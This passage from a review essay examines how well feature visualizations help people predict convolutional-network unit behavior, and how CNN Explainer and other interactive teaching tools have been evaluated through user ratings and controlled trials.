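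Published pictures of units are often hand-picked, which could make a method look better than it is. People were slightly more accurate on channels chosen because they looked easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

A second experiment, with 23 people, compared lay participants with experts, who knew feature visualization or at least convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues expected a difference but found no significant one (*p* = .44), though they could have missed a small advantage with so few participants. Participants again scored higher with photographs (91%) than with synthetic images (72%). Their score with photographs was almost the same as in the first experiment, but their score with synthetic images was ten points lower.

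The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image per channel, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. Many publications show just one synthetic image for a unit. A reader who relied on that image would do only 14 percentage points better than guessing, even on photographs from the two ends of the unit's activation range.

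Photographs may have an advantage here because the question is also about photographs. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' snouts, and most of the photographs that activate it show dogs on lawns. The correct answer will probably show a dog on a lawn too, so a participant who thinks the unit detects lawns will still get it right. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs for prediction, but a correct answer still doesn't show whether the participant knows what activates the unit.

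### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to be better than photographs at showing what causes an activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a plain color. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose which copy would activate the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit responds to snouts should choose the copy with the snout visible, while someone who thinks it responds to lawns may well choose the other.

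Five groups of 50 online workers did the task. One group had no reference images. The others had synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues:

| Task | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
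| Two covered copies of one photograph | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

By the definition above, synthetic images have a utility of about 32 percentage points in the first task and 7 in the second. In the covering task, all four kinds of reference images were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. So the synthetic images showed no advantage over the others at revealing causes. The photographs also no longer did significantly better than the rest, possibly because a background that merely accompanies the cause does not help in this task.

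People scored 60% without reference images because the part of a photograph that matters to a unit also tends to be conspicuous. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules that use no information about the unit. One always chooses the copy in which the main object is less covered, and the other always chooses the copy in which the square hides the more uniform area. Both rules scored 63%, only about 4 points below the participants with reference images.

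Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The researchers excluded anyone who failed hidden checks, such as a few trials with obvious answers. Two of the researchers also did the whole task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online workers.

They also measured how often two participants gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of trials on which the two participants agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The values were at most 0.40. If both participants choose each side half the time, a value of 0.40 means they agree on 70% of trials. Participants were therefore using some of the same information, but often drew different conclusions from the same pictures. Those who saw only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another.

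Accuracy varied widely between units. People found a unit that seemed to respond to something yellow and black easy, but scored clearly below chance on one in an early layer. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the activations of the two copies differed more, so some of the errors come from trials on which both squares had a similar effect. The choice of units and photographs may also explain why people reached 87% with the same 2017 method in VITAL's user study, which used a similar task. A square of fixed size can't isolate a small or irregular feature, so even a person who understood the unit perfectly might fail on some trials.

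### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and is small by later standards. Larger networks, or networks trained on more images, could plausibly have units that are easier to understand. A network with more units has less need to make one unit respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they use features people recognize.

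In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this by using the two-photograph task to compare nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the answers passed the quality checks.

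With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to these scores. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both, and people's scores with them seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that the speckle in these images is related to such examples, but photographs were still far more helpful.

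In most of the networks tested, people predicted units in later layers about as well as units in early ones, so a unit that supposedly detects a whole object was no easier to predict than one that detects a texture. The exceptions were a ResNet and a vision transformer that had learned to match images with captions, where people predicted units in later layers better.

The scores of about 80% depend on using the most extreme photographs. In a further test on two ResNets, the researchers replaced these with photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. The researchers tested the 95th and 85th percentiles only with photographs as references, and accuracy dropped further.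 Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not always easy to predict with less extreme ones.

This is the experimental counterpart of Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about what a unit's extremes do not determine. People who had seen the extremes of real, trained units could predict little about those units' responses to photographs that were only slightly less extreme.

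The harder test is a fair measure of what people know about a unit, even if the unit responds to one thing at its maximum and to something else at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of such a mixture in the distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder photographs should involve the same kind of behavior. But a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a mixture. If dogs give a unit activations around 10 and flowers around 6, with enough spread in both, the two groups can merge into one smooth tail. In that case, people's failure on the harder test shows that the reference images left out the flowers.

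### Replacing the participants with a computer

The same researchers estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They therefore published their data so that others could develop an automatic measure. They tried two simple ideas themselves, that units are easier to predict if they respond to few images or if their activations are concentrated in one part of the image, but neither worked.

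*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score that is computed without human answers and correlates well with those already collected. According to the project page for *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also ranks the nine networks in the same order as people's answers did. A workshop paper with that title describes a further experiment with people that supported the score's predictions.

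Researchers must check such a score against tests on people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared existing computer measures of explanation quality with such tests and found that the measures did not reflect what helped people. But even an automatic measure that reproduces people's scores has the same limits as the task they were given. If people can get a high score by matching lawns, the measure will count the unit as easy to understand.

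### What CNN Explainer's users said and did

To learn what students find hard, Wang and colleagues began by interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 people who had already studied convolutional networks. A central difficulty was connecting the arithmetic of one layer with the structure of the whole network, so CNN Explainer lets users move between the two.

They then observed 16 students (seven doctoral, seven master's and two undergraduate) using the tool in sessions of about 50 minutes. On average, the students rated their own knowledge of convolutional networks at 2.06 out of 5. Each student heard a five-minute overview of convolutional networks and a three-minute introduction to the tool, then explored it freely while thinking aloud. At the end they filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

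The average ratings were above 6 on a seven-point scale for every question except whether the tool was easy to understand. Nine of the students said they liked being able to see both the overall structure and the detailed calculations. The study had no knowledge test or comparison group, so it can't show how much the students learned, or whether they would have learned as much from a textbook. Part of what they learned may have come from the five-minute overview.

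The students' comments and behavior are more informative than their ratings. They rated the animations highest of any feature, and many watched the sliding filter several times. But they didn't say they understood convolution until they had also read the explanatory text or looked at the formula. Wang and colleagues suspect the animation helps people check an idea they have already formed, and say only a controlled experiment could test this.

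Some beginners learned how a layer works without learning why it is there. One understood what max pooling computes, but found it counterintuitive that shrinking the representation makes the network better. Another asked why the layer doesn't take the minimum instead, and said of the layers in general, "I don't know why we compute them." A third asked why the network needs ReLU.

These questions are hard to answer by displaying a single trained network. Feature maps show what pooling does to one image, but seeing its benefits requires comparing the network with one that lacks pooling, or testing it on many shifted copies of the image. Wang and colleagues suggest letting users replace ReLU with a linear function and watch the predictions change. This could mislead users, because the weights were trained with ReLU and the network might fail without it even if ReLU had no advantage. A fair comparison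 would require retraining the network with the linear function.

In their paper on the prototype, Wang and colleagues planned a trial that would randomly assign undergraduates to the tool or to ordinary tutorials, textbooks and videos, and quiz them before and after. The later paper on CNN Explainer still lists such a study as future work. There appears to be no published controlled trial of whether an explainer teaches people how convolutional networks work.

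### Comparing tools by their ratings

In the most recent comparison, Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to try seven tools, including CNN Explainer and their own NeuroViz, for five to seven minutes each and in random order. All the students already knew how neural networks learn. Afterward they rated each tool's usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100, where 68 is about average, and its workload and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These are the mean ratings for three of the tools:

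| Tool | Usability | Workload (lower is better) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |

Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that the difference in usability between NeuroViz and CNN Explainer narrowly missed statistical significance. However, they corrected twice for making six comparisons, by multiplying the *p*-values by six and also dividing the significance threshold by six. With either correction alone, the difference is significant.

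The makers of the top-rated tool ran this study, and its questions were mostly about training, which CNN Explainer leaves out. Sharma and Rawassizadeh acknowledge that the short sessions may also have put complicated tools at a disadvantage. CNN Explainer's usability score was slightly below average here, but students in its own study had given it excellent ratings after a guided introduction and much more time, so ratings depend on the setting as well as the tool. In Sharma and Rawassizadeh's study, 19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer said the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were, but nobody tested whether the students could explain or predict anything better than before.

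In *GNN 101*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reused CNN Explainer's questionnaire for a tool about graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule. Seven teaching assistants and seven students new to the subject tried it. Average ratings were again 6 or higher out of 7, but the teaching assistants rated it higher than the students did. A display can seem clear to people who already understand the subject and still confuse the people it is meant to teach. Lu and colleagues didn't test knowledge either, partly because learning such a subject takes a long time and the closest alternatives take over 40 minutes to read.

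### Controlled trials on related topics

Rențea, Migut and Krijthe (2025), in *Are Interactive Visualizations in Machine Learning Education Helping Students?*, ran a randomized trial at Delft University of Technology. They assigned 20 first-year computer science students to interactive figures and 20 to static ones, with the same text. The static figures were saved views of the interactive ones. The students studied two topics: gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. A test before and after measured each student's gain as a share of what they could still learn:

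$$g=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{1-\text{pre}}$$

A student who goes from 10% to 55% has a gain of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

For PCA, the average gain was 0.53 with interactive figures and 0.32 with static ones (*p* = .003). For gradient descent, the gains were 0.50 and 0.49, with no measurable advantage for the interactive version even though it had an extra figure. The researchers left that figure out of the static version because it made no sense without interaction.

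Rențea and colleagues suggest that interaction helps more with abstract topics, since PCA relies on linear algebra while gradient descent is closer to the calculus the students already knew. They also say that their PCA figures may have been better. The groups were small, so the results are imprecise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of interactive figures is 0.08 to 0.35 for PCA and −0.16 to 0.18 for gradient descent. The trial is good evidence that interactive figures can help, but for gradient descent the effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. An earlier study they cite, on signal processing in electrical engineering, found that more interactivity did not improve students' conceptual knowledge and worsened their understanding of procedures.

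Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2022), in *exploRNN*, compared an interactive tool with text. Their topic was recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as sentences one step at a time. They randomly assigned 37 participants from a university course on deep learning to the tool or to an illustrated text with the same information. Both groups spent a little over 40 minutes on average, then answered 11 open questions that tested recall of facts, comprehension, and transfer to new situations:

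| Type of question | Text | Interactive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Comprehension | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Transfer | 58.0% | 68.3% |

Bäuerle and colleagues had expected the group using the tool to do better on recall, comprehension and transfer. They report that the text group did significantly better on recall (*p* = .028), and that the groups did not differ significantly on comprehension or transfer. They still conclude that the tool is particularly helpful for deeper understanding, which the data don't establish. The transfer scores are based on three questions, and the published standard deviation for the text group is 69.5 points, which is impossible for scores between 0% and 100%.

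The evidence on recall is also weaker than reported. The published test statistic corresponds to a two-sided *p* of about .056, so .028 seems to be a one-sided value. A one-sided test is appropriate only for a difference in the predicted direction, and this difference went the other way. The text group had also started out more motivated, though the analysis adjusted for that. The results don't show that either format was clearly better, though there is some sign that text helps people remember terms. One participant who used the tool said the name of the training algorithm hadn't mattered while using it, which could plausibly explain why.

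### Where ratings and scores disagree

In the exploRNN trial, the group that used the tool rated it 4.35 out of 5 for how much they would like to use it, while the text group rated the text 3.27. The tool group also found the subject less difficult. The test scores did not show that the tool taught better, so the ratings alone would have been misleading. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that a smooth, step-by-step tool may create an "illusion of knowing", so that people stop before they have learned enough; readers of a text can see when they have reached its end.

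The Delft trial had the opposite result. Students learned more about PCA from the interactive figures than from the static ones, but motivation ratings alone (3.48 out of 5 for the interactive figures and 3.52 for the static ones) would not have shown this benefit.

Participants' ratings also didn't match their scores in the prediction experiments. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of a channel's response to photographs. The answers varied widely and were neutral on average, although the same images raised accuracy from about 50% to 82%. Several participants found the images exhausting to interpret, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable. The researchers were often surprised that people had chosen correctly and couldn't see how they had done it. A person may therefore be able to use a picture without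 being able to say what it shows. Much of the evidence about layers consists of names that people have given to units, and the ability to match photographs doesn't show that those names are right.

Ratings are a reasonable guide to whether people will use a tool, which they must do before it can teach them anything. Prediction scores measure whether people can apply what they have seen to new cases, but only to cases like those in the test, as the drop at the 99th percentile shows. Knowledge tests come closest to measuring learning, though the result depends on the questions. In the exploRNN trial, a test with only recall questions would have favored the text, and one with only transfer questions might have favored the tool. Neither trial tested the students again weeks later.

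A test of a convolutional-network explainer could borrow from the prediction experiments. Students might look at an image and a filter they haven't seen before, then predict how the feature map would change if the image moved one pixel to the left, or which details pooling would remove. One of CNN Explainer's users did something similar without being asked. After learning that the input has separate red, green and blue channels, he predicted that a photograph of a red bell pepper would give high values in the red channel, then loaded the photograph to check. Research on older algorithm animations, which Wang and colleagues cite, suggests that making such predictions helps people learn, while watching an animation doesn't automatically help.
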